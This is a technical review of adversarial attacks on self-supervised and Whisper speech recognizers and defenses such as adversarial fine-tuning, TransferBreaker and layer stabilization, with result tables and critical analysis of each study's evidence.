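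Noise tolerance can still help a defender indirectly. Olivier and Raj defended Whisper base with random smoothing, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. This reduced WER under PGD at 35 decibels from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised WER on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. WER on clean speech would probably have risen more in a model less tolerant of noise.

### Undefended models in 2026

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, from October 2026, tests the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM against a strong white-box attack on four classification tasks. Each pretrained model stays frozen, and a simple linear classifier uses the outputs of its layers. The table gives accuracy on clean audio, followed by accuracy under attack at 30 decibels.

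| Task | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords | 95.2% → 5.5% | 94.2% → 5.9% | 96.1% → 7.5% |
| Intent of a command | 94.1% → 2.7% | 97.0% → 4.6% | 96.7% → 3.1% |
| Identity of the speaker | 87.6% → 0.5% | 90.6% → 0.7% | 94.3% → 0.8% |
| Emotion | 67.5% → 0.8% | 68.9% → 0.9% | 71.2% → 1.3% |

The emotion task has four possible answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. WavLM seems to have gained very little from its denoising task, scoring at most two percentage points higher than the other models on keywords. For comparison, full adversarial fine-tuning brought wav2vec 2.0 to 82.9% on keywords under the same attack limit.

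These scores are far below the keyword accuracy of about 65% that Wu and colleagues measured in 2021, mainly because the attacks are stronger. The 2021 attacker did not know the task, while the 2026 attacker computes gradients through both the encoder and the classifier. The 2026 test also counts a clip as correct only if the model gets it right under all four attacks, each run for 50 steps from two starting points. The 2021 figures therefore measure robustness to an attacker who knows only the public encoder, and they overestimate white-box robustness.

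Transcription fails just as completely. The next table averages Nafez and colleagues' results across Polish, Portuguese and Arabic for four public recognizers under white-box attack at 27 decibels. XLSR is a multilingual wav2vec 2.0, and MMS is a larger model from the same family, with a billion parameters.

| Recognizer | Self-supervised pretraining | Clean WER | WER under attack | Character error rate under attack |
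|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | Yes | 27.9% | 114.7% | 61.5% |
| MMS | Yes | 22.3% | 137.4% | 71.7% |
| Whisper medium | No | 25.3% | 143.4% | 85.0% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | No | 22.5% | 148.3% | 82.5% |

WER exceeded 100% for every model in every language. The self-supervised models kept more of the correct characters, probably because CTC's errors are more localized than those of Whisper's decoder.

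### Noise augmentation and multi-task learning

Noise augmentation and multi-task learning also use no adversarial examples, and they require much less computation than adversarial training. Noise augmentation adds background noise and echo to the training speech and varies its speed. Multi-task learning trains the encoder on a second task alongside transcription.

Pizzi and colleagues trained four kinds of recognizer on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with and without noise augmentation, and attacked each one with Carlini and Wagner's method. In each cell, the first number is without augmentation and the second is with it. The last column gives how many decibels the perturbation's peak is below the speech's peak, so a lower number means the attacker needed a louder perturbation.

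| Recognizer | WER on noisy speech | Targeted success | Decibels below speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 35.4 → 35.4 |
| Recurrent, 5,000 word pieces | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% | 27.2 → 23.9 |
| Recurrent, 1,000 word pieces | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% | 42.0 → 37.7 |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 56.3 → 54.9 |

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation improves adversarial robustness. It did so for the two recurrent models, which also gained the most on noisy speech, but the attack still succeeded at least 74% of the time on them and every time on wav2vec 2.0 and the Transformer. Noise augmentation is worth using for ordinary noise, but it is a very weak defense against adversarial attacks.

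Training wav2vec 2.0 with speed changes alone forced the attacker to use a perturbation almost 6 decibels louder, but training it with speed changes, noise and echo together gave no such advantage. Since the second recipe also includes speed changes, the small gain from the first may have been an accident of one training run.

Multi-task learning protected better against targeted attacks. In *Hear No Evil*, Das and Chau (2022) fine-tuned a public English recognizer whose encoder feeds both a CTC layer and an attention decoder. They also trained some versions to classify the speaker's accent as US or Indian. The table shows target WER under PGD, where a higher number means the output matched less of the attacker's chosen phrase.

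| Tasks in training | Part that produces the transcript | Target WER, 500 steps | Target WER, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | CTC | 37.5% | 7.1% |
| Decoder | Decoder | 93.4% | 49.8% |
| CTC and decoder | Both | 61.6% | 20.4% |
| CTC and decoder | Decoder | 100.0% | 63.3% |
| Decoder and accent | Decoder | 97.6% | 57.8% |
| CTC, decoder and accent | Decoder | 100.7% | 67.0% |

The biggest differences come from the choice of output layer. Under Das and Chau's attack, which targeted every part of the model that contributed to the output, a recognizer that used only CTC produced the attacker's phrase almost perfectly after 2,000 steps. The hybrid model was much easier to control when CTC contributed to its transcript. Kürzinger and colleagues had found that CTC improved transcripts under attack, but their perturbations targeted only the decoder. CTC's vulnerability to Das and Chau's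 attack matters for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT because most recognizers built on them use CTC alone.

When the decoder produced the transcript, adding both CTC and accent recognition to training raised target WER from 49.8% to 67.0%. The extra tasks did not seem to hurt ordinary transcription. Clean WER was 16.6% for the model trained only with a decoder and 15.9% for one that also learned to recognize accents.

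The attack was demanding in some respects because it allowed large perturbations. Their total size (the square root of the sum of squared changes) could reach 2.0. For a five-second clip with samples between −1 and 1 and an RMS amplitude of 0.05, this allows an SNR as low as about 17 decibels, and many listeners would notice that much noise. But the target phrases were lorem ipsum, a mock Latin filler text. An attention decoder trained on English learns which words tend to follow each other and may resist Latin more than a plausible English command, so its advantage over CTC could be smaller in a real attack.

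It is also unclear how many of the speaker's own words the models still transcribed correctly, because Das and Chau say that error rates against the correct transcript followed the same trend but give no figures. The attack was still becoming more effective against even the best model when it stopped, with target WER falling from 73.7% to 67.0% over the last 500 steps.

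## Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained speech models

Self-supervised pretraining leaves speech models open to white-box attacks, so developers who start from a public model have to add robustness themselves, usually through adversarial fine-tuning. Two studies from October 2026 adapt this method to the way people use pretrained models. One assumes that the attacker has the public model but not the private, fine-tuned copy. The other makes the pretrained model robust once, before anyone has chosen a task for it. The studies share three authors, so they are not fully independent.

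### An attacker who has only the public model

Nafez and colleagues aimed to protect privately fine-tuned recognizers from perturbations that an attacker builds using the public base model, without ever querying the private one.

Perturbations often fail to transfer between models with different designs. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, perturbations built on CTC models did not transfer to Whisper, possibly because Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override damaged sound. But a fine-tuned model stays much closer to its base, so attacks built on the base can still work even after a lot of training. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two recognizers on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Increasing the training data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered WER under these attacks by only 4 or 5 points, to about 82%.

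The main experiments in the TransferBreaker paper cover four public models and three languages, with about 30 hours of training speech per language. Under attacks built on the base model, average WER was 92.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 42.8% after standard adversarial fine-tuning, and 27.8% with TransferBreaker, the paper's own method. TransferBreaker changes how the training examples are made and adds a penalty on the model's internal representation.

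### Examples built on a frozen model

Standard adversarial fine-tuning computes each perturbation from the model's current weights. TransferBreaker instead computes about half of its adversarial examples from only the base model, whose weights stay fixed. Each takes ten PGD steps with momentum. The minimum SNR in training is 22 decibels, which allows perturbations about 1.8 times as large as those in the 27-decibel tests.

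A first-order approximation shows how the two kinds of training differ. Let gₜ be the gradient of the fine-tuned model's loss with respect to the audio, and g_b the same gradient for the base model. For a small perturbation,

Lₜ(x + δ) ≈ Lₜ(x) + gₜ · δ

If no sample can change by more than ε, the worst perturbation is ε · sign(gₜ). Standard adversarial fine-tuning therefore minimizes roughly

Lₜ(x) + ε · Σᵢ |gₜ,ᵢ|

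which reduces the model's sensitivity to every audio sample i. An attacker who has only the base model uses ε · sign(g_b) instead, so training on base-model examples minimizes roughly

Lₜ(x) + ε · Σᵢ gₜ,ᵢ · sign(g_b,ᵢ)

This reduces sensitivity in only one direction for each recording, which is an easier goal.

Suppose a recording has three samples, the base model's gradient is positive for all of them, and the fine-tuned model's gradient is (1, −3, 2). An attack computed on the base model adds ε to every sample, so to first order it changes the fine-tuned model's loss by ε(1 − 3 + 2) = 0. A white-box attack matches the signs of the fine-tuned model's gradient and raises the loss by ε(1 + 3 + 2) = 6ε. Training on adversarial examples from the base model can therefore stop attacks computed on that model while leaving the fine-tuned model vulnerable to attacks that use more accurate gradients.

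The approximation is rough because the test attacks take 50 steps and a real recognizer's loss is curved, but its main prediction held. Recognizers trained only on clean speech and base-model examples did well against base-model attacks and much worse against attackers who knew more.

Frozen examples could also cause label leaking, because each perturbation is a fixed function of the recording and its correct transcript. There is no sign that this happened, since WER was higher under the base-model attack than on clean speech for every recognizer and language tested with this kind of training.

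### The latent regularizer

Nafez and colleagues noticed that recordings with more transcription errors under attack also tended to have encoder outputs that moved further from their clean values. They therefore added a penalty on this movement, which they call Latent Jacobian Regularization:

penalty = (1/d) · ‖ hₜ(x + δ) − h_b(x) ‖²

Here hₜ(x + δ) is the fine-tuned encoder's output for the attacked recording, h_b(x) is the frozen base encoder's output for the clean one, and d is the number of values compared.

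To first order, the attack moves the fine-tuned encoder's output by J · δ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the audio. The penalty discourages both this movement and drift from the base model during fine-tuning, because it measures distance from the base model's output. At the start of fine-tuning the two models are identical, so the penalty measures only the attack's effect.

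Comparing the attacked output with the fine-tuned model's own clean output would remove the drift term. On Polish with the medium-sized Whisper model, that version lowered WER under the base-model attack from 28.4% to 26.6%, while the frozen-reference version lowered it to 24.2%. Across three recognizers and three languages, the frozen-reference version reduced WER by an average of 3 points.

Reducing movement did not reliably lower WER in proportion. For Polish, the regularizer cut the measured squared movement by about two thirds in Whisper and about 90% in wav2vec 2.0, but WER fell by 4.2 points in Whisper and only 1.7 in wav2vec 2.0. How much a given movement matters depends on how close the output layer is to producing a different word.

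### Mixed-gradient examples

An attacker who knows about TransferBreaker can apply it to the public model with other speech data, then build perturbations on the result. Defending against this surrogate requires examples that also exploit weaknesses of the model being trained. At step j of n, the mixed-gradient attack (HybridGrad) follows

(1 − γj/n) · g_b/‖g_b‖₁ + (γj/n) · gₜ/‖gₜ‖₁

with γ = 0.5. Over ten steps, the weight on the fine-tuned model's gradient rises from 5% to 50%.

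A small perturbation raises both losses if it has a positive dot product with both gradients. Adding the gradients favors such perturbations, because the gradients reinforce each other at samples where the two models agree. Nafez and colleagues argue that these shared weaknesses are the ones likely to survive fine-tuning, and so the ones a surrogate would reveal.

For each training batch, a random draw decides whether to use the base-model attack or the mixed-gradient attack, with equal probability. The complete loss is

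Lₜ(x) + 4 · Lₜ(x + δ) + 2.5 · penalty

so attacked speech counts four times as much as clean speech.

The mixed-gradient examples are less specialized than argued. On models trained only with base-model examples, they produced WERs of 58% to 64%, compared with 62% to 70% for white-box attacks. Training on them is therefore fairly similar to training on white-box examples, which may explain why the full method was about as robust to white-box attacks as standard adversarial fine-tuning.

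### Results by what the attacker knows

The table separates TransferBreaker into its components. The first two result columns show average WER over Polish and Portuguese for the medium-sized Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 XLSR and MMS. The white-box column excludes MMS, and a dash marks a combination without a published white-box result.

| Fine-tuning method | Attack built on the base model | Attack built on a surrogate | White-box attack |
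|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 38% | 45% | 58% |
| Base-model examples | 23% | 57% | 66% |
| Base-model examples and regularizer | 21% | 56% | – |
| Base-model and standard examples | 29% | 45% | – |
| Base-model and mixed-gradient examples | 27% | 44% | – |
| Full TransferBreaker | 24% | 43% | 58% |

If the attacker has only the public model, the simplest version, base-model examples with the regularizer, is the better choice. Its average WER was 21%, slightly lower than the full method's. The mixed-gradient examples raise WER by a few points against this attacker but lower it by about 12 points against one who uses a surrogate model.

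Against the surrogate attack, the full method's WER ranged from 37.2% to 48.9% across the six combinations of model and language. The surrogate was trained on audiobooks, while the private models were trained on volunteers' recordings from Common Voice. On Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, attacks using a surrogate trained on the same recordings as the private model raised WER to between 45% and 53%, and white-box attacks to between 54% and 61%.

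TransferBreaker has a clear advantage against base-model attacks, but standard adversarial fine-tuning does nearly as well against the more knowledgeable attackers. Under the surrogate attack, standard adversarial fine-tuning averaged 45.0% and TransferBreaker averaged 43.1%. The white-box results were within 0.6 points of each other for every model and language tested. Nafez and colleagues don't report variation between training runs, so these differences are too small to favor either method.

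That advantage held when Nafez and colleagues tried seven other attacks built on the base model, including 1,000-step PGD, one that concentrates on the speech in a recording, and several designed to transfer better. If the attacker picked the most damaging attack for each model and language, the full method's average WER would rise from 24% to 26%. A joint attack on six checkpoints from the surrogate's training was about 2 points stronger than an attack on the finished surrogate.

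The method also worked with very little training data. With about two and a half hours of Finnish speech, it reduced WER under the base-model attack from 96.3% to 26.0%. With slightly less Vietnamese speech, it reduced WER from 94.3% to 34.6%.

Cleaning the audio before passing it to an ordinarily fine-tuned Whisper was much less effective than TransferBreaker. On Polish, WER under the base-model attack was 64.2% with a speech denoiser and 51.8% with a diffusion model that regenerates the recording, compared with 44.0% for standard adversarial fine-tuning and 24.2% for TransferBreaker. The attacker did not compute gradients through either clean-up method, so an adaptive attack would probably raise WER further.

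### Making every layer stable before the task is known

TransferBreaker has to be repeated for every language or task. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, by Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, moves most of the work into a single stage that needs no labels. For each classification task, a developer then keeps the model frozen and trains a mixture of its layers, along with a linear classifier that takes the mixture as input.

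#### When a prediction survives an attack

Let z be the mixed representation of a clean recording. The classifier gives each class j the score wⱼ · z + bⱼ, so the correct class y beats class j when

(w_y − wⱼ) · z + (b_y − bⱼ) > 0

Dividing this score gap by the length of w_y − wⱼ gives the distance from z to the boundary between the two classes:

mⱼ = [ (w_y − wⱼ) · z + (b_y − bⱼ) ] / ‖w_y − wⱼ‖₂

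An attack moves the representation from z to z + r. The score gap then changes by (w_y − wⱼ) · r, which can't be larger in size than ‖w_y − wⱼ‖₂ · ‖r‖₂. After division by the length of w_y − wⱼ, the distance to the boundary has shrunk by at most ‖r‖₂. The correct class therefore still wins if

‖r‖₂ < m

where m, the margin, is the smallest of the distances mⱼ.

Suppose there are two classes, with w_y − wⱼ = (3, 4) and a score gap of 2. The length of (3, 4) is 5, so the margin is 2/5 = 0.4. If an attack moves the representation by 0.3, the gap shrinks by at most 1.5 and the prediction holds. A movement of 0.5 could shrink the gap by 2.5 and change the prediction, but it might also run parallel to the boundary and leave the gap unchanged, so staying within the margin is sufficient but not necessary for the prediction to hold.

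A defender can thus reduce the movement or enlarge the margin. Mousavi and colleagues do each in a separate stage.

#### Reducing the movement

The first stage trains the whole pretrained model on 100 hours of unlabeled speech. For each layer ℓ, it measures the squared distance dℓ between the clean and attacked frames, divided by that layer's typical squared activation. A value of 0.04 means that the frames have moved by about 20% of their usual size. PGD looks for the perturbation that maximizes

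(1/β) · log[ (1/L) · Σ over layers ℓ of exp(β · dℓ) ]

where L is the number of layers. With β = 30, this expression follows the layer that moves most, but it is smooth enough to train on. Training then lowers the same quantity, plus a second term that keeps the clean representations close to those of the original model.

Controlling the layer that moves most matters because a future task may use any mixture of layers. The mixing weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the mixture can't move more than that layer does. Averaging over frames, which turns a recording into one vector, can't increase the movement either. Therefore, ‖r‖₂ ≤ √(max dℓ) for every mixture.

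This explains the choice of objective, but it is not a guarantee. PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, so the true movement may be larger than the one it finds. Mousavi and colleagues therefore use movement and margin as diagnostics and measure robust accuracy separately.

Stabilizing only the final layer was much less effective. On wav2vec 2.0, it raised robust accuracy by 22.6 points averaged over four tasks, compared with 39.3 points for stabilizing the average layer and 43.8 for concentrating on the worst layer. It kept the final layer very steady, but most of the earlier layers moved more than under the other versions tested.

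Dropping the term that preserves clean representations reduced movement the most, by 93%, but raised robust accuracy by only 13.5 points. A model can keep its output steady by giving different recordings similar representations, but this also moves those representations closer to the class boundaries. The limited benefit of TransferBreaker's regularizer on wav2vec 2.0 may have a related cause.

#### Enlarging the margin

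In the second stage, the developer trains the layer mixture and classifier for a particular task on clean speech, then adjusts only the classifier. Ordinary cross-entropy does not directly control the margin. Doubling all the weights and biases in the example above would double the score gap and lower the loss on a correctly classified recording, but it would also double the length of w_y − wⱼ, so the margin would still be 0.4.

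The second stage therefore rewards distance directly, using a smooth version of the smallest distance:

m_soft = −τ · log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(−mⱼ/τ)

With τ = 0.1, all nearby boundaries contribute instead of only the nearest one. Training minimizes cross-entropy minus 2 · m_soft. On wav2vec 2.0, this raised robust accuracy by 4.2 points, compared with 1.7 points for a version that used the exact minimum. Neither version requires adversarial examples for the new task.

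### What full adversarial training still adds

The next table shows robust accuracy on wav2vec 2.0 Large at 30 decibels. The undefended average was about 2%.

| Training | Keywords | Intent | Speaker | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer stabilized | 38.2% | 36.1% | 15.6% | 9.8% | 24.9% |
| All layers stabilized | 62.2% | 61.0% | 34.8% | 26.5% | 46.1% |
| All layers stabilized, margin enlarged | 67.4% | 66.7% | 37.7% | 29.6% | 50.4% |
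| All layers stabilized, classifier trained on attacked speech | 71.8% | 69.0% | 39.8% | 31.8% | 53.1% |
| Full adversarial training for each task | 82.9% | 77.5% | 53.0% | 38.7% | 63.0% |

The two-stage method gained 48 points over the undefended model, about four fifths of the almost 61 points gained by full adversarial training, and required much less computation for each new task. Most of the 13-point gap comes from leaving the pretrained model frozen, since training the classifier on attacked speech recovered less than 3 of those points.

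The results on emotion are weaker than the gain suggests. A classifier that always chose the most common of the four emotions would be right at least 25% of the time, and no attack could change its output. The two-stage method's accuracy under attack is barely better, at 29.6%, and full adversarial training reached only 38.7%.

HuBERT and WavLM gave similar results, averaging 54.0% and 55.3% with the two-stage method. The three figures come from a single run of the first stage per model, so they do not show how much that stage's outcome varies. The classifiers were trained three times, with fairly consistent results.

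The evaluation used the same four white-box attacks on the defended and undefended models. One was designed against the defense and minimized the normalized margin. If AutoPGD, a standard attack that adjusts its own step size, had been the only test, the two-stage method on wav2vec 2.0 would have scored 54.5% instead of 50.4%.

All four tasks assign one label to a whole recording, and averaging over frames can cancel part of the movement. A recognizer must be right at many points, so good classification results may not carry over to transcription.

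### Attention consistency, decoding trajectories and weighted margins

Other researchers have kept the usual white-box examples and changed the training loss. For transcription, Mousavi and colleagues point to vulnerable attention consistency regularization, a method by Wang, Wu and Liu (2026). It first compares Whisper's activations on clean and attacked speech to find the layers that an attack disrupts most. It then penalizes differences between the clean and attacked versions in those layers' features and attention weights. The attention weights determine how much each part of the recording influences the others.

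This resembles TransferBreaker's regularizer, but it applies to selected layers instead of the encoder's final output. The motivation is that people use large pretrained models for their accuracy, so they will not accept a defense that reduces it much. The experiments mostly use Whisper on LibriSpeech, so it is unclear how well the method works in other languages or on noisy recordings.

Liao and colleagues compared standard adversarial training on Whisper-small with three variants, called decoding-trajectory, margin-weighted and translation-invariant training. The research they cite for these defenses is about images, and they do not describe how the decoding-trajectory version works. Its name suggests the loss follows the tokens the decoder produces, which would address the mismatch between teacher forcing and real use.

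*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced margin weighting, which gives more weight to training examples near the decision boundary because small perturbations can most easily push them across. But a difference between a network's outputs measures distance to the boundary imperfectly. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a larger gap between raw scores does not always mean a larger true margin. Rescaling a linear classifier's weights, for example, changes its scores without moving the boundary, so the two-stage method divides by the length of the weight vector.

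Translation-invariant attacks, also developed for images, use perturbations designed to still work when the input shifts slightly. The table compares the four versions on English speech, with every attack built on the original Whisper-small.

| Adversarial training on Whisper-small | WER under PGD | WER under PGD with momentum and variance tuning | WER under the speech-feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
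| Standard | 8.7% | 30.3% | 71.3% |
| Decoding-trajectory | 8.1% | 30.9% | 67.2% |
| Margin-weighted | 9.6% | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| Translation-invariant | 9.8% | 39.1% | 70.6% |

Standard adversarial training did about as well as any of the variants and was the best of the four methods against the strongest waveform attack. The four methods ranked in the same order under that attack in Mandarin. Decoding-trajectory training had a small advantage against the speech-feature attack in English, but still got two out of three words wrong.

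These tests used only transferred attacks, so a variant could still have an advantage against a white-box attacker. The feature attack also doesn't require the attacker to have the same kind of model as the target. Built on Whisper-small, it raised WER to 39.8% on an undefended HuBERT recognizer and 42.1% on an undefended wav2vec 2.0 recognizer, both of which use CTC, unlike Whisper.

### Does standard adversarial training over-constrain a recognizer?

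Nafez and colleagues attribute the weak results of standard adversarial fine-tuning against base-model attacks to its goal of resisting every perturbation within the budget. A recognizer makes a long series of predictions, and Whisper chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 50,000. They argue that the goal is too broad for such a model and can constrain it too much.

Doubling the number of epochs from four to eight lowered WER on Polish under the base-model attack from 44.0% to 41.5% for Whisper and from 33.7% to 31.4% for wav2vec 2.0. Four epochs of training on base-model examples had given 22.4% and 24.0%, respectively. Insufficient training therefore explains only a small part of the gap, but this does not show that over-constraint explains the rest.

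A simpler explanation is that training on base-model examples exposed models to almost exactly the attack they were later tested on, while standard adversarial fine-tuning used a different one. In the white-box test, standard adversarial fine-tuning did better instead, with an average WER of 58%, compared with 66% for training on base-model examples alone.

Results from the combined methods are also evidence against over-constraint. TransferBreaker was as robust to white-box attacks as standard adversarial fine-tuning and far more robust to base-model attacks, so a model can have that level of white-box robustness and still resist base-model attacks. Adding base-model examples to standard ones lowered average WER under base-model attacks from 38% to 29%. Replacing the standard examples in this mixture with mixed-gradient ones lowered it only to 27%. If the standard examples had been severely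 over-constraining the model, removing them should have helped more.

The results by model size don't clearly support the claim either. A larger model should be better able to satisfy many constraints, but under base-model attacks TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning was about 12 points for MMS (1 billion parameters) and 10 points for wav2vec 2.0 XLSR (300 million). The advantage was larger for the two Whisper models, at 21 and 17 points. This is the best evidence for the claim, because Whisper has the large vocabulary and the decoder that depends on its own earlier output. However, that decoder also tends to invent words after it makes an error, which could widen the gap in WER without any over-constraint.

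Other studies show that standard adversarial training doesn't always work badly for transcription. Liao and colleagues trained a Whisper-small model this way, and it had a WER of 8.7% under transferred PGD. However, they tested it on English audiobooks, which are easier to transcribe than the recordings in the TransferBreaker experiments. Kürzinger and colleagues reported that adversarial training lowered WER on ordinary speech from 18.3% to 16.5%. This is weak evidence because only a small share of their training batches contained attacked speech and the models they compared differed in size.

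Standard adversarial fine-tuning looks poorly suited to defending against an attacker who has only the base model, and over-constraint remains an unproven explanation. Measuring errors on the attacked training recordings would help distinguish over-constraint from overfitting. An over-constrained model would do badly even on those recordings, whereas a model that had overfitted to 30 hours of speech would do well on them and fail on new ones.

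## Effect on word error rate for clean and noisy speech

Adversarial training raised word error rate (WER) on clean speech in some studies and lowered it in others. Much of the difference comes from the researchers' goals. Those who used adversarial examples to improve ordinary accuracy chose the perturbation size that gave the fewest errors on unattacked speech, so their final results leave out sizes that raised WER. Those who wanted a defense chose the size with attacks in mind and accepted some loss of accuracy. The choice of baseline also matters, because several studies compare an adversarially trained model with one that differs in size or training data.

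### Adversarial examples as data augmentation

In 2018, Sun and colleagues used FGSM training to try to make a recognizer more robust to noise, so they tested it only on unattacked speech. Their main corpus was Aurora-4, which contains sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* read aloud. Its 7,138 training recordings, some clean and some with added noise, were made with two different microphones. They perturbed the mel filter-bank features and chose ε = 0.3 after trying several perturbation sizes on development data.

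| Aurora-4 test set | Ordinary training | With FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.21% | 3.51% |
| Noise | 6.08% | 5.84% |
| Channel distortion | 6.41% | 5.79% |
| Noise and channel distortion | 18.11% | 14.75% |
| All | 11.05% | 9.49% |

More than 90% of the overall improvement comes from the hardest set, which has both noise and channel distortion. That set also counts heavily in the average, because the two noisy sets each have six times as many sentences as the other two. The error rate on clean speech went up, but the clean set has only 330 sentences, so the rise amounts to perhaps 15 words and could be chance.

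The second corpus, CHiME-4, contains speech recorded on a tablet on buses and in cafés, pedestrian areas and streets. With ε = 0.1 and a different kind of feature, WER fell from 30.55% to 28.82% on the real recordings and from 26.57% to 25.16% on the simulated ones. Among the real recordings, WER fell most for buses, where it was highest (43.95% to 41.00%), and least for streets, where it was lowest (18.68% to 18.23%).

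To test whether these gains came simply from extra variety in the training data, Sun and colleagues ran a control that replaced the gradient's signs with random ones. They ran it only in combination with teacher-student training, where a network given the clean version of each recording supplies target probabilities for a student network given the noisy version. Teacher-student training alone reduced the Aurora-4 average to 9.70%. Adding random perturbations of ±0.3 lowered it to 9.48%, while adding FGSM perturbations of the same size lowered it to 8.50%, so most of the further gain came from the direction of the perturbation.

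In this experiment, the word error rate (WER) on clean speech rose from 2.86% to 3.08% with FGSM perturbations and to 3.62% with random-sign perturbations. I think the small increase with FGSM is probably real, since FGSM training raised clean WER both with and without a teacher.

### Keeping the perturbed speech realistic

Later work on accuracy tried to make adversarial examples that stay close to natural speech. Kim, Shim and Chang (2023), in *General-purpose Adversarial Training for Enhanced Automatic Speech Recognition Model Generalization*, replaced the gradient step with a small convolutional network, the converter, which rewrites the features of each clip. The converter learns alongside the recognizer and minimizes

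−L(recognizer) + α · D

where L is the recognizer's loss on the rewritten clip, D is the mean squared difference between the rewritten and original features, and α is 1,000. The first term rewards changes that cause errors, and the second keeps those changes small without imposing a fixed ε. The recognizer trains on both versions of every clip, and developers discard the converter after training.

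Kim and colleagues tried this on eleven combinations of recognizer and training set, all using LibriSpeech, and overall WER fell in every one. The table gives the relative reduction across LibriSpeech's development and test sets for the four recognizers they trained on two amounts of transcribed speech.

| Recognizer | 100 hours | 960 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Conformer | 5.6% | 5.3% |
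| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 3.1% | 4.5% |

The absolute gains on strong models are small. For wav2vec 2.0 Large with 960 hours, WER went from 2.2% to 2.0% on the clean test set and from 4.5% to 4.4% on the harder one.

Adversarial examples seem to produce only part of the improvement. Kim and colleagues removed each term of the converter's loss in turn while fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 Base on 100 hours:

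| Converter's loss | WER, clean test set | WER, harder test set |
|---|---|---|
| No converter | 6.1% | 13.3% |
| Adversarial term only | 6.4% | 13.7% |
| Distance term only | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Both | 5.3% | 12.4% |

With no penalty on distance, the converter could distort the speech without limit, and accuracy suffered. In the third row, which used only the distance term, the converter learned within a few epochs to copy its input, so the recognizer mostly trained on two identical copies of each clip. WER still fell by about 40% as much as with the full method. This reduction may come from processing each clip twice per step, probably with different random masking and dropout.

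The full method also beat virtual adversarial training, a more conventional label-free method that Miyato and colleagues introduced. The baseline in the table already used SpecAugment, a standard technique that masks random blocks of time and frequency. Adding virtual adversarial training to that baseline lowered WER to 5.8% and 13.0%, about the same as the copying converter.

Qi and colleagues also wanted realistic adversarial examples. They perturb a phoneme representation inside the network to raise the CTC loss, while trying to keep the model's predictions similar for the original clip and a copy with added noise, echo, altered pitch or missing sections. They fine-tuned SpeechLM on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks and tested it on eight other collections, including meetings, talks and company earnings calls.

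| Training | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, harder | Average of the eight other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 3.34% | 7.38% | 36.47% |
| Altered copies only | 3.34% | 7.35% | 34.18% |
| Phoneme perturbations only | 3.32% | 7.34% | 35.18% |
| Phoneme perturbations guided by altered copies | 3.32% | 7.28% | 32.58% |

Word error rate on audiobooks barely changed. The 0.02-point difference on the clean set is about ten words in 50,000. The improvement was on unfamiliar speech, where ordinary augmentation helped more than unguided adversarial training. Guided adversarial training helped most, which is surprising because the printed algorithm uses the altered copies only to guide the attack and never trains the model on them.

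They also retested the 2018 FGSM method on SpeechLM and reported an average of 36.24%, which is almost no gain. However, the eight scores printed for that method average 35.0%, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. They describe the method as a waveform attack, whereas Sun and colleagues perturbed features. The retest is therefore weak evidence that FGSM augmentation stops helping once the recognizer is good.

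In *MetaCORA*, Dai, Chan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper for Hong Kong Cantonese, a language with little training data. They used adversarial examples and a contrastive loss, which pulls matching features together and pushes others apart. During training, they adjusted the perturbation size ε, the step size and one setting of the contrastive loss based on validation performance. Their method gave a lower WER than standard fine-tuning, including on noisy speech, and removing any component made the results worse. Tuning ε for ordinary accuracy is unlikely to settle on a value that harms that accuracy, so this result provides little evidence about the perturbation sizes a defense would need.

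### Clean error rates in the defense studies

Results were mixed in the studies that aimed at robustness. The last column shows how the baseline differs from the adversarially trained model.

| Study and test speech | Baseline | Adversarially trained | Difference in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huq and colleagues, PGD training, English | 28.8% | 33.2% | None |
| Huq and colleagues, mixPGD, English | 28.8% | 29.0% | None |
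| Kürzinger and colleagues, English talks | 18.6% | 16.5% | Over three times as many parameters |
| Joshi and colleagues, English | 4.5% | 4.7% | No random smoothing or extra training |
| Liao and colleagues, English | 4.8% | 5.7% | No fine-tuning |
| Liao and colleagues, Mandarin (character errors) | 6.3% | 5.5% | Fine-tuned on other data |
| Nafez and colleagues, standard method, three languages | 16.4% | 20.3% | None |
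| Nafez and colleagues, TransferBreaker, three languages | 16.4% | 18.9% | None |

Wherever the baseline matches, adversarial training raised clean WER, and both of the improvements come from unmatched comparisons.

In results from Nafez and colleagues, whether adversarial fine-tuning raised or lowered WER on clean speech depended on the baseline. Before any fine-tuning, the four public recognizers they tested averaged 24.5% on clean speech across three languages. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 16.4%, and standard adversarial fine-tuning reduced it to 20.3%. In all twelve combinations of model and language, adversarial fine-tuning gave a lower clean WER than the public model but a higher one than ordinary fine-tuning on the same recordings.

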